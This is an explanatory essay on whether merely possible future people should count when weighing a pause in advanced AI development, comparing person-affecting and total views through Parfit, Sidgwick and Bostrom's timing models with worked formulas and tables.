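# Do merely possible future people count when weighing an AI development pause?

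## Which people does an AI pause affect, and which of them are merely possible?

An AI pause is a deliberate delay, voluntary or imposed, in developing or deploying the most advanced AI systems. Most people who call for one fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. They think it might escape human control and kill everyone, and that researchers could lower this risk with more time. Acceleration, the opposite, means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, or opposing measures that delay it. Its supporters point to the people who would die during a delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die each day, and advanced AI might have saved some of them by speeding up medicine. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause, though nobody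 knows how many of those deaths an earlier launch would prevent.

How the risk compares with the harm of delaying AI depends partly on facts, such as how large the danger is and how much a delay would reduce it. It also depends on a moral question about people who do not exist yet. If superintelligence killed everyone, some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and nobody would ever be born again. Whether the absence of future births gives us a further reason to avoid the disaster, and how strong a reason, is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many.

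### What pause proposals ask for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would require states to outlaw superintelligence and any training run (the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters) of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and could carry out smaller ones freely. The treaty has unlimited duration, so it is in effect a pause without an end date, although Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

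Under one clause, the council of a new international agency could exempt particular activities, including medical technology, from the limits by a two-thirds vote. Patients would lose less under a pause with generous exemptions of this kind than under a halt to everything, but they would still lose something. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a similar halt that might last decades, and they concede that it would forgo beneficial AI capabilities.

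The furthest-reaching proposal in American politics in 2026 came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human performance across a wide range of tasks. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

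Leaders of AI companies have asked for something milder than a ban. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to make AI safer. He does not call this a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also distinguishes pacing from stopping, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). A slowdown is still a deliberate delay, so it raises the same moral question as a ban, though the wait would be shorter and the reduction in risk presumably smaller.

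### Existing, necessary and merely possible people

Suppose a legislature with authority over every AI developer votes in January 2027 on a ten-year pause. A company will launch superintelligence at the end of 2027 if the legislature rejects the pause, or at the end of 2037 if it approves it.

Existing people are those alive when the choice is made. A 74-year-old man with heart failure, for example, would probably live to see a launch in 2027 but probably not one in 2037. People do die a few years before their disease becomes curable, as Amodei's father did.

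Necessary people are those who exist or will exist whichever option the legislature picks. They include everyone who already exists, since a vote can't change the fact that they have lived. They also include some people not yet born, such as a child due in March 2027, who will, barring misfortune, be born whether or not the pause passes, because even the early launch is months away.

Merely possible people, whom philosophers also call contingent people, would exist under some of the available options but not others. For example, a girl born in 2040 in a world that paused AI development would almost certainly never have existed if development had continued. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, even a split-second change in the timing of conception would very probably produce a different child.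 A policy as large as an AI pause would change which jobs people take, which towns they move to and which evenings they spend at home. After some years, hardly any conception would take place exactly as it would have without the pause.

That is why she is merely possible even if the early launch goes well. Other children would then be born in 2040 in place of her and her classmates. If the early launch killed everyone, there would be no children in 2040. The cases differ morally as well as biologically, because the choice determines which people will live in the first case and whether anyone will live in the second.

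The table below shows three scenarios. Gains and losses are relative to a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, assuming that the later launch succeeds.

| | Launch now and succeed | Launch now and die out | Pause and launch later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | Gain longer and healthier lives | Lose all their remaining years | Gain if they survive until the launch; otherwise no gain |
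| Necessary people not yet born | Gain from infancy | Lose almost their whole lives | Gain from about the age of ten |
| Merely possible people | One population comes into existence | Nobody comes into existence | A different population comes into existence |

The bottom row contains no gains or losses because philosophers disagree about whether coming into existence can benefit anyone. The legislature can only choose to launch or to pause. If it launches now, either of the two "launch now" columns, success or extinction, could follow with some probability. A launch in 2037 after a pause might also go wrong, so the case for waiting depends on that risk being smaller.

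The phrase "future people" covers both of the lower rows, which causes much confusion. Someone who says that a pause would protect future people could mean the child due in March, who will exist whether or not we pause and whose life a fatal launch would cut short. That is an ordinary claim about protection. The speaker could instead mean the girl born in 2040 and everyone who comes after her, who would never exist if a launch were fatal. Anyone who thinks we should pause for their sake needs an argument that lives that never begin can give us reasons.

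Nearly all future people are merely possible. If extinction at the end of 2027 is possible, the only people who will be born no matter what are, roughly, the babies whose mothers were already pregnant at the time of the vote. Climate policy also changes which individuals are born, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but people who argue about it usually assume that someone will be alive in 2140 to live with the results, which is in dispute in the argument over AI.

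Children alive today are existing people, even though most of a pause's effects on them, good or bad, would come decades from now. An appeal to "our children's future" may therefore concern only existing people. Who counts as merely possible also depends on the date of the choice. A girl who will be born in 2040 is merely possible today, but if a legislature voted on a pause in 2045, she would be an existing person with as strong a claim as anyone else.

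### Impersonal and person-affecting views

On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any particular person. The standard example is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Welfare here means how well people's lives go for them. The total view treats all the rows of the table alike. A happy year in the life of the girl born in 2040 adds as much to the total as an equally happy year in the life of the man with heart failure. If everyone dies in 2027, the loss includes all the good lives that would have followed, possibly a great many.

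The philosopher Jan Narveson put the idea behind person-affecting views into a slogan: we want people to be happy, but we are "neutral about making happy people". In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley turns the second half of the slogan into a definition. Person-affecting views hold that, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. "Other things equal" sets aside cases in which a new child would burden or help somebody else.

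Thornley rejects these views but grants that there are intuitions on both sides. If we decline to create a happy person, no existing person is worse off, and it is hard to see who could complain. But the life we decline to create could contain everything that makes our own lives worth having, such as joy, knowledge and love.

The simplest person-affecting view, presentism, counts only the welfare of people alive now. In the example, it counts the man with heart failure but not the girl born in 2040. If personhood begins at birth, it also excludes the child due in March, which is surprising because the child will be born within weeks whatever the legislature decides. Bostrom's model of the best launch date considers only existing people, and he calls this standpoint simply "person-affecting". On Thornley's definition, presentism is one of several person-affecting views, and a conclusion that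 follows from it may not hold for the others.

Other person-affecting views give some weight to people who do not exist yet, but they differ on cases in which we will create one person or another. Thornley imagines a choice between creating Amy, whose life would be barely worth living (welfare level 1), and creating Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (level 100). A narrow view permits us to create Amy, while a wide view requires us to create Bobby. If the choice were between Bobby and nobody, both would permit either option, as person-affecting views do by definition. The presentist view is narrow because neither Amy nor Bobby is alive now, so the difference between their lives gives a presentist no reason to prefer Bobby.

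Narrow and wide views can therefore disagree about a pause, but only when comparing futures in which humanity survives. A successful launch in 2027 and a successful launch in 2037 would be followed by different populations. If the later, more careful launch led to a better society, and the two populations were about the same size, a wide view would count the better lives of the later people in favour of pausing, but a narrow view need not. When the alternative is extinction, the comparison is between some people and none, and neither kind of view requires us to create happy future generations for their own sake.

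### Which outcome is better, and what we are required to do

Strictly stated, the total view only ranks outcomes from better to worse, while Thornley's definition of a person-affecting view covers only what we must do and what we may do. A person could accept both, believing that a world with billions of additional happy people is better but that nobody has a duty to bring it about.

Her position is coherent but needs some defence. We often excuse people from doing what would be best because it would demand too much of them, as when someone declines to give a kidney to a stranger. But the neutrality in a person-affecting view is meant to hold even when creating the happy person would burden nobody. So she has to explain why we may choose the worse outcome even when the better one would burden nobody.

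The total view implies a duty only with a further premise, such as that we must always choose the option with the best expected result. Classic total utilitarianism includes this premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that theory as the model of an impersonal one. Someone who accepts this theory will think the legislature must pause if the prospect of future generations makes a pause the option with the best expected result, even though the man with heart failure will die waiting.

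Some person-affecting views are also about which outcomes are better or worse. Thornley sets out two claims that often appear together: existing cannot be better for a person than not existing, and one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person. If both are true, an outcome cannot be better merely because happy people will live in 2040. This is a stronger claim than that we have no duty to create those people, so refuting it would not show that we have such a duty.

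Even someone who holds the stronger position can condemn a launch that kills everyone, because it would be worse for the eight billion people who lose their lives. The disagreement is over what the absence of later generations adds to that loss. Thornley notes that the interests of existing people already give us some reason to reduce the risk of extinction, and that if person-affecting views are false, many of the alternatives give us a further, possibly strong, reason. How much this matters to the vote depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. If a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 1%, people alive today might well favour it for their own sakes. If it cut the risk from 2% to 1.9%, few of those with ten years or less to live would gain by waiting, and the case for the pause would have to rest much more heavily on the people of 2040 and after.

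## What follows if every possible happy life counts?

On the total view, happy lives make the world better, whoever lives them, and extinction would prevent an enormous number of them. Someone who holds this view and thinks we should choose whatever has the best expected result therefore has a reason for caution about superintelligence. On these assumptions, if humanity goes on to survive for a very long time, a pause that reduces the risk of extinction even slightly is worth more than what is lost by waiting.

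Most of the premises are claims about facts:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| An extra happy life makes the outcome better, whenever it is lived | Moral |
| We should choose the option with the best expected outcome | Moral |
| Future lives would mostly be worth living | Largely empirical |
| If humanity survives, vast numbers of people will live | Empirical |
| A pause lowers the chance of extinction | Empirical |
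| Humanity would not soon die out from some other cause | Empirical |

### Extinction in Sidgwick and Parfit

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the total view its classic statement in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). Utilitarians already agreed that we should produce the greatest happiness, but he thought many of them had overlooked what to do when a larger population would be less happy on average. He proposed maximizing the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. He also held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, so posterity counts as much as we do, except that our effects on it, and even its existence, are less certain. He assumed that life on average contains more pleasure than pain, because most people act as if death were one of the worst evils.

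Sidgwick (1907) wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even if nobody died early. He still allowed individuals to stay celibate, because there was no danger that everyone would copy them and people then tended to have too many children rather than too few. The total view counts in favour of having another happy child when that would raise the total. John Q (2026) argues in *Utilitarianism* that utilitarianism went wrong with Sidgwick, as part of a critique of pro-natalism, the belief that people should have more children.

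Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the people alive and one that kills them all. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people. The second would kill only 80 million more, but those 80 million are the people who could have had descendants. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so almost all of civilization's possible history is still to come.

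Parfit expected utilitarians to agree with him because of the happiness that extinction would prevent. He also expected agreement from people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness but a great deal in science, art and progress towards a just world, because they would expect the highest achievements to lie in future centuries. So a person can reject the total view and still think that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves.

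In a talk many years later, Parfit imagined that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died. He asked whether that would be bad. Acceleration might similarly give people alive today very long lives while adding some risk that nobody comes after them. In another late work, Parfit wrote that principles are "deeply mistaken" if they imply that it would be no worse if there were no future people. He granted that the mistake isn't obvious, because we may doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

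### Why speed looks urgent, and why safety matters more

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known version of the argument, which begins with the losses from delay. An advanced civilization could spread to other stars, whose energy goes to waste until then. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay then loses the potential for more than ten trillion (10¹³) human lives. If advanced computers could run simulated human minds, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

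For a utilitarian who counts every possible happy life, reducing existential risk matters more than advancing technology quickly. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Settling the stars one second sooner would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. But galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay we could realistically cause would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

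The arithmetic is simple. Let L be the expected length in years of the good future that follows a successful launch. Let p be the amount by which a pause lowers the chance of losing that future, and D the length of the pause. The pause gains about p × L years of good future and loses about D years, so it is worthwhile if

p × L > D.

With a billion-year future and a reduction of one percentage point, p × L is 10 million years.

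The number of people does not appear in this formula because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. Anyone who finds the settlement of galaxies far-fetched can therefore run the argument with a stable population on Earth. The result depends mostly on how long humanity would last. If that is a million years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years of delay.

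In the legislature example, a ten-year pause followed by a billion-year future breaks even if it lowers the risk by only one in 100 million. A reduction from 2% to 1.9%, which gives many elderly people little reason to wait, is 100,000 times larger.

Bostrom noted that the conclusion does not need strict utilitarianism and can survive some discounting of future goods, but it can't survive much. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, a billion-year future is worth only about a hundred undiscounted years, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay. The huge figures therefore depend on Sidgwick's principle that the date of a person's life does not matter. Bostrom also thought that utilitarians who count only existing people should care more about speed. In his 2026 paper on timing, he left the impersonal side of the question for future work.

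### Why a pause has to lower the risk

The total view supports a pause only if it would reduce the risk, so two people who agree completely about the value of future lives can still disagree about whether to pause. On Bostrom's lower figure, a ten-year pause that left the risk unchanged would forgo more than 10²¹ potential lives. Someone who holds the total view and believes that waiting would make no difference to safety should therefore favour acceleration. If a pause would raise the risk, for instance because careless developers would overtake careful ones, a holder of the total view should oppose it even more strongly than someone who cares only about people alive today.

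The relevant risk is also the total risk of humanity dying out, from any cause. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from the launch from 5% to 4%, but would leave humanity with a 0.2% risk of dying out in some other way during the wait, which a successful early launch would have removed. The pause would then lower the total risk by about 0.8 percentage points. A longer pause that improved safety less could raise the total risk instead.

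Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that challenges to the arguments for that risk may also weaken the case for longtermism and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. A legislator cannot use population ethics to determine whether those challenges succeed.

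The quality of future lives is uncertain too. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading longtermist, is optimistic because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but reply that harm is much easier to cause. A driver could kill a crowd of people on any day, but usually has no way to save that many. So people who mean no harm might still, through side effects and mistakes, produce a future that is on average worse than nonexistence. If that were the most likely future, survival would no longer be a benefit on the total view.

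Persson and Savulescu's argument gives better grounds for thinking that a terrible future is possible than for expecting one. It has always been easier to harm people than to help them, yet they agree with MacAskill in assuming that most people today have lives worth living. If the danger comes from accidents with powerful technology, that is also a reason to introduce superintelligence carefully.

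### Can anyone predict effects over a billion years?

Some supporters of acceleration reject the whole calculation because nobody can foresee consequences that far ahead. Even on housing policy, experts disagree about effects only two or three decades away, despite plenty of data. These supporters argue that we would never accept a catastrophic war now for its supposed benefits over the next billion years, and they see no reason to treat AI policy differently.

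The best reply is that the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than almost anything else about the distant future. To predict how a housing law passed today will affect people in the year 3000, we would have to know what everyone does in between. If everyone dies in 2027, nobody is left to change the outcome, so the effect is permanent. We would still have to predict whether a pause would prevent extinction, which is hard, but that forecast concerns the next decade or two.

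The critics' second point, that a pause might only postpone the same gamble, is harder to answer. If a launch would carry a 10% risk in either 2027 or 2037, waiting ten years would have made it no safer. Supporters of acceleration tend to expect this, because planes, cars and anaesthesia became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong. (Some add that AI systems which replaced humanity would carry civilization on, so the future would not be empty.) Defenders of the pause can fairly reply that people can learn from an accident only if somebody survives it, but they also have to explain what researchers would do with the time and why it would help.

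Even a pause that prevented extinction in 2027 might not secure a long future, because something else could kill everyone a few centuries later. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists often overestimate the value of reducing risk because they look at the total risk over all of history instead of the risk in each period, ignore the background risk from other causes, and neglect how populations actually grow or shrink.

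The length of delay worth accepting depends heavily on background risk. If humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to last only about 1,000 years. Lowering the risk from launching superintelligence by one percentage point is then worth about ten years of delay instead of 10 million, so a ten-year pause that achieved this would only break even. People who expect the world to remain very dangerous after superintelligence should therefore see less to gain from surviving its launch.

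The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that we should give some credence to a future in which the risk of extinction falls almost to zero. Humanity might get there by spreading so widely that no single disaster could reach everyone. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and humanity would then last a billion years. The expected length of the future is then at least 10 million years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is again worth 100,000 years of delay. It seems right to allow for this possibility, since it would be odd to be 99.9% certain that the danger will never pass. But nearly all the value in the calculation now comes from a scenario with a 1% chance of happening.

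### Tiny chances of vast value

Bostrom wrote that even "the slightest effect" on the chance of eventually settling the stars outweighs any effect on the timing. Taken literally, this favours a programme with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction, and so of making 10²³ lives possible, over one that will certainly save a million people. In expectation the first programme is worth 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as the second, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far *fanaticism*, and many of them take it as a sign that something is wrong with the theory.

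One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The threshold is hard to set, and small contributions can add up. If a thousand safety teams each lower the risk by one in a million, each team might treat its own work as negligible, yet together they lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

A better answer for an AI pause is that the probabilities needn't be tiny. People who fear superintelligence usually put the risk at several per cent or much higher, and they hope a pause would remove a good part of it. A person can refuse to gamble on one chance in 10¹⁵ and still take one chance in a hundred seriously, as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

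The case for caution is usable only where there is real evidence that a pause would noticeably change the risk of extinction. No one could tell whether a given pause would lower that risk by one in 100 million or raise it by the same amount. Under the total view's formula, even effects that small would decide the matter, but the view offers no practical guidance about them.

### Do eight billion people become a rounding error?

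Supporters of acceleration also object that if every possible happy life counts, the interests of people alive today count for almost nothing. Eight billion people are less than one part in ten trillion of 10²³ possible people. Some who make this objection would reject such a morality even if they thought AI was more dangerous.

Their arithmetic is correct, but a pause can pass the test above even when few people would vote for it. One example is a ten-year pause that lowers the risk of extinction by two in 100 million. In expectation, it would save 160 of the people now alive from being killed by superintelligence, but 620 million people would die during the pause, and an earlier launch might have saved many of them.

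A defender of the total view can reply that it gives every living person full weight. The man with heart failure loses only because so many other people would benefit from the opposite choice. We already accept this reasoning when an ambulance service stations its crews where they can help the most people. The objector needs to explain why we should reason differently when the others have not been born.

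Giving possible people a reduced weight doesn't help much. At a billionth of the weight of an existing person, 10²³ possible people still count for as much as 10¹⁴ existing ones, more than ten thousand times the present population. A more promising compromise keeps the claim that happy lives add value but drops the claim that we must always choose the best expected outcome. A government might then owe its citizens some protection that no number of possible people can override, but still treat the prospect of future generations as a strong reason when its citizens' own interests are closely balanced. A reduction in risk would no longer automatically justify a pause.

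If a pause would cut the risk substantially, the conflict may not arise. A cut of ten percentage points would save 800 million existing people in expectation.

### The repugnant conclusion

The most famous objection to the total view is that, for any flourishing population, the view ranks some larger and drearier one higher. Parfit named this the *repugnant conclusion*. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives, at welfare level 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1, would have a total of 2,000 billion, so on the total view the second population is better. Parfit compared the drearier population to a heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop, which together might hold the greatest mass of milk.

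He found the conclusion very hard to accept, and took it as strong grounds for resisting the total view. But he also showed that it is hard to avoid, with an argument that runs through three populations. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at level 100 | 1,000 billion |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at level 100, and 10 billion others at level 50 | 1,500 billion |
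| B | 20 billion people at level 80 | 1,600 billion |

A+ is A plus extra people who have good lives and affect nobody else, so it does not seem worse than A. B seems better than A+, because the worse-off half gains 30 each, the better-off half loses only 20 each, and everyone ends up equal. It follows that B is not worse than A, even though everyone in B has a lower quality of life than anyone in A. If we also believe that adding happy people makes the outcome better, then B is better than A, and repeating the steps leads to a vast population of people at level 1.

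Anyone who rejects the argument has to say either that it would have been better if the extra people in A+ had never lived, or that moving from A+ to B is no improvement. Both claims are hard to believe. The repugnant conclusion still counts against the total view, but less heavily than it first appears to, because the alternatives also have unwelcome implications. Parfit hoped someone would find a theory that avoids all such implications, which he called Theory X, but admitted he had not found it.

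The case against extinction can be made without the total view. A legislature weighing the risk of extinction needs to know only whether a long succession of very good lives would be better than none, because it will never have to choose between ten billion wonderful lives and two trillion dreary ones. One way to say yes while rejecting the repugnant conclusion is to hold that lives add value only above a certain quality, an idea Parfit discussed as the Valueless Level. Extinction would still prevent every future life above that level. But the higher someone sets the level, the more confident they have to be that people will live well after superintelligence, since on this view a million years of drab survival would add nothing.

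## What follows if only people alive today count?

On the total view, lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than saving time. Presentism doesn't give extinction risk such clear priority, because the same living people stand to lose from both extinction and delay. In the 2003 paper that made the total view's case for caution, Bostrom wrote that a utilitarian concerned with existing people would have to balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of their dying together in a catastrophe.

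The balance depends on what technology could do for people alive today. If none of them would live to enjoy much of it, they would each lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Bostrom thought this would be a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone who wanted to help existing people might reasonably work on any of these. The balance changes if medicine could halt ageing within their lifetimes. He argued that forecasts of technology have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance of this below 1%, and that even a 1% chance of an enormously long and good life might be worth more than 40 ordinary years. People alive today would all lose that chance if humanity went extinct, and some would lose it if a delay meant they died before the medicine arrived.

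In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom models this trade-off in a series of models that count only people alive today. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery, but refusing it isn't safe either. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence often use.

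His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will bring everyone's yearly risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. The probability of this is the launch risk, x. Launching raises life expectancy if

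(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any launch risk below about 97%.

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life were also twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends on the assumption about ageing. Someone who expects cures for the main diseases but no great extension of life should accept a risk of at most one in three.

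At a launch risk of 97%, the average person could expect to live equally long with or without superintelligence. That doesn't make the risk acceptable, because waiting until the launch is safer may be better than either launching now or never launching.

### How long to wait

Suppose the launch risk would be p₀ today, and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). For a launch at time t, the average person's expected remaining life is

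E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting would gain as much as it would lose. Let P be the launch risk on that date. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about r × P. It also adds a year of ordinary life, which is a fraction m₁ of the 1,400 years. But during that year a fraction m₀ of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. Gains and losses are equal when

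rP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P), so P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk is already lower than that, waiting only costs lives, and the best time is now.

If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, to 45%, then 40.5%, the continuous rate r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the accepted risk is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6%. The best wait is about 9.4 years, which is how long the risk takes to fall to that level (50% × 0.9^9.4 ≈ 18.6%).

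Launching immediately, with a 50% risk of killing everyone, would give the average person an expected 700 years of life, and waiting 9.4 years would give about 910. After 30 years of waiting, the launch risk would be only 2%, but more than half of the people in the model would have died by then. Expected life would fall to about 670 years, which is worse than launching immediately.

The pace of safety research has a surprising effect. The table keeps the initial risk at 50%:

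| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Launch risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 31.8% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

When safety research is fast, the risk soon falls and a short wait is enough. When it is slow, each year of waiting adds too little safety to outweigh the deaths during that year, so the best choice in the model is to accept a much higher risk. Very long waits are best only when the risk starts extremely high and falls slowly. If it starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years. If the initial risk is above 97% and research does not reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

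The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as some critics object, but the best launch date hardly depends on it. Even if people lived forever after a successful launch, the best wait in the 10% case would shorten only from 9.4 years to 9.1, and the accepted risk would rise from 18.6% to 19.2%. The changes are small because a longer life after launch makes safety and speed more valuable in nearly the same proportion.

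### The model's death rate is too high

The yearly death rate before the launch matters much more, and Bostrom's figure for it is hard to defend. He sets it at 2.5% because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average remaining life of 40 years. But real death rates aren't constant. The world's population is young, so relatively few people will die in the next decade and many more in the decades after that. Bostrom himself cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. In his model, 22% of the population dies during a ten-year wait, compared with about 8% at the actual rate.

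This difference is large enough to change whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 1%. The average person has an 80% chance of surviving if the launch happens now. With the model's death rate, they have a 77% chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch, so launching now is slightly better. With the actual death rate, that chance rises to about 91%, and pausing is clearly better.

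Putting 0.8% into the timing formula also changes the main example. The best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the accepted launch risk falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than 20 years, because the death rate of the people waiting would rise as they aged. Even so, a presentist who accepts the rest of Bostrom's model could support a much longer pause than his tables suggest.

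### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The next table applies his formulas to the same example (an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year) and keeps his death rate of 2.5%. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Best wait | Launch risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
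| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting means caring less about a benefit because it comes later. It gives people a reason to wait longer, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. But if life after the launch would be much better, people who discount also want that better life to begin soon. If the difference in quality is large enough, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date earlier.

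The quality of life after launch affects the best launch date only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example would do best to wait about 3.6 years and accept a 34% risk. Waiting makes sense as long as the odds of reaching that life are rising faster than people are dying, however good it would be.

The last row reflects a caution that most people share. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this by supposing that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times. He takes the exponent from health economics studies of ordinary human lifespans, so applying it to a life of 1,400 years is largely guesswork. A person who valued the later centuries much less could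 reasonably demand a far lower risk.

### Whose interests favour speed?

An average hides large conflicts between people. Suppose the 74-year-old man with heart failure has a 20% chance of dying each year. By the same formula, he gains from an immediate launch if its risk is below about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death may be 0.1%, would do better if the launch were delayed for decades.

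People who are poor or miserable also have reason to favour speed, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom bases a prioritarian argument for an earlier launch on this. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are the worst off, giving their interests extra weight justifies accepting more risk for a shorter wait.

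The old have fewer years left than the young, but they may not be worse off, because they have already had many more. Bostrom considers the idea that about 70 years makes a full life, so that dying at 30 is a great misfortune and dying at 80 is not. Anyone who accepts this should give more weight to the young and want superintelligence launched considerably later. Bostrom rejects the idea. He suggests that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they often bring pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would have given up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

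The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't settle who has the strongest claim when the young and the old want different things. A six-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had a far shorter life than a man who died at 74 during a pause. A prioritarian who compares whole lives rather than people's current prospects might therefore give children the most weight and favour waiting.

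Concern for relatives does little to settle the conflict. Many old people would accept some delay for their grandchildren's sake, and many young people would accept some risk for their parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Pausing late and testing for safety

All the versions so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then examine the real system instead of only weaker ones, run it under restrictions and use it to help with their research. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, slower for several years, and then very slow indefinitely.

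On these assumptions, the best pause often comes at the last stage and lasts months or a few years. In several of his scenarios, people gain most if developers speed up until the system exists and then stop for a while. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Such a pause would start later and end sooner than the legislature's ten-year ban.

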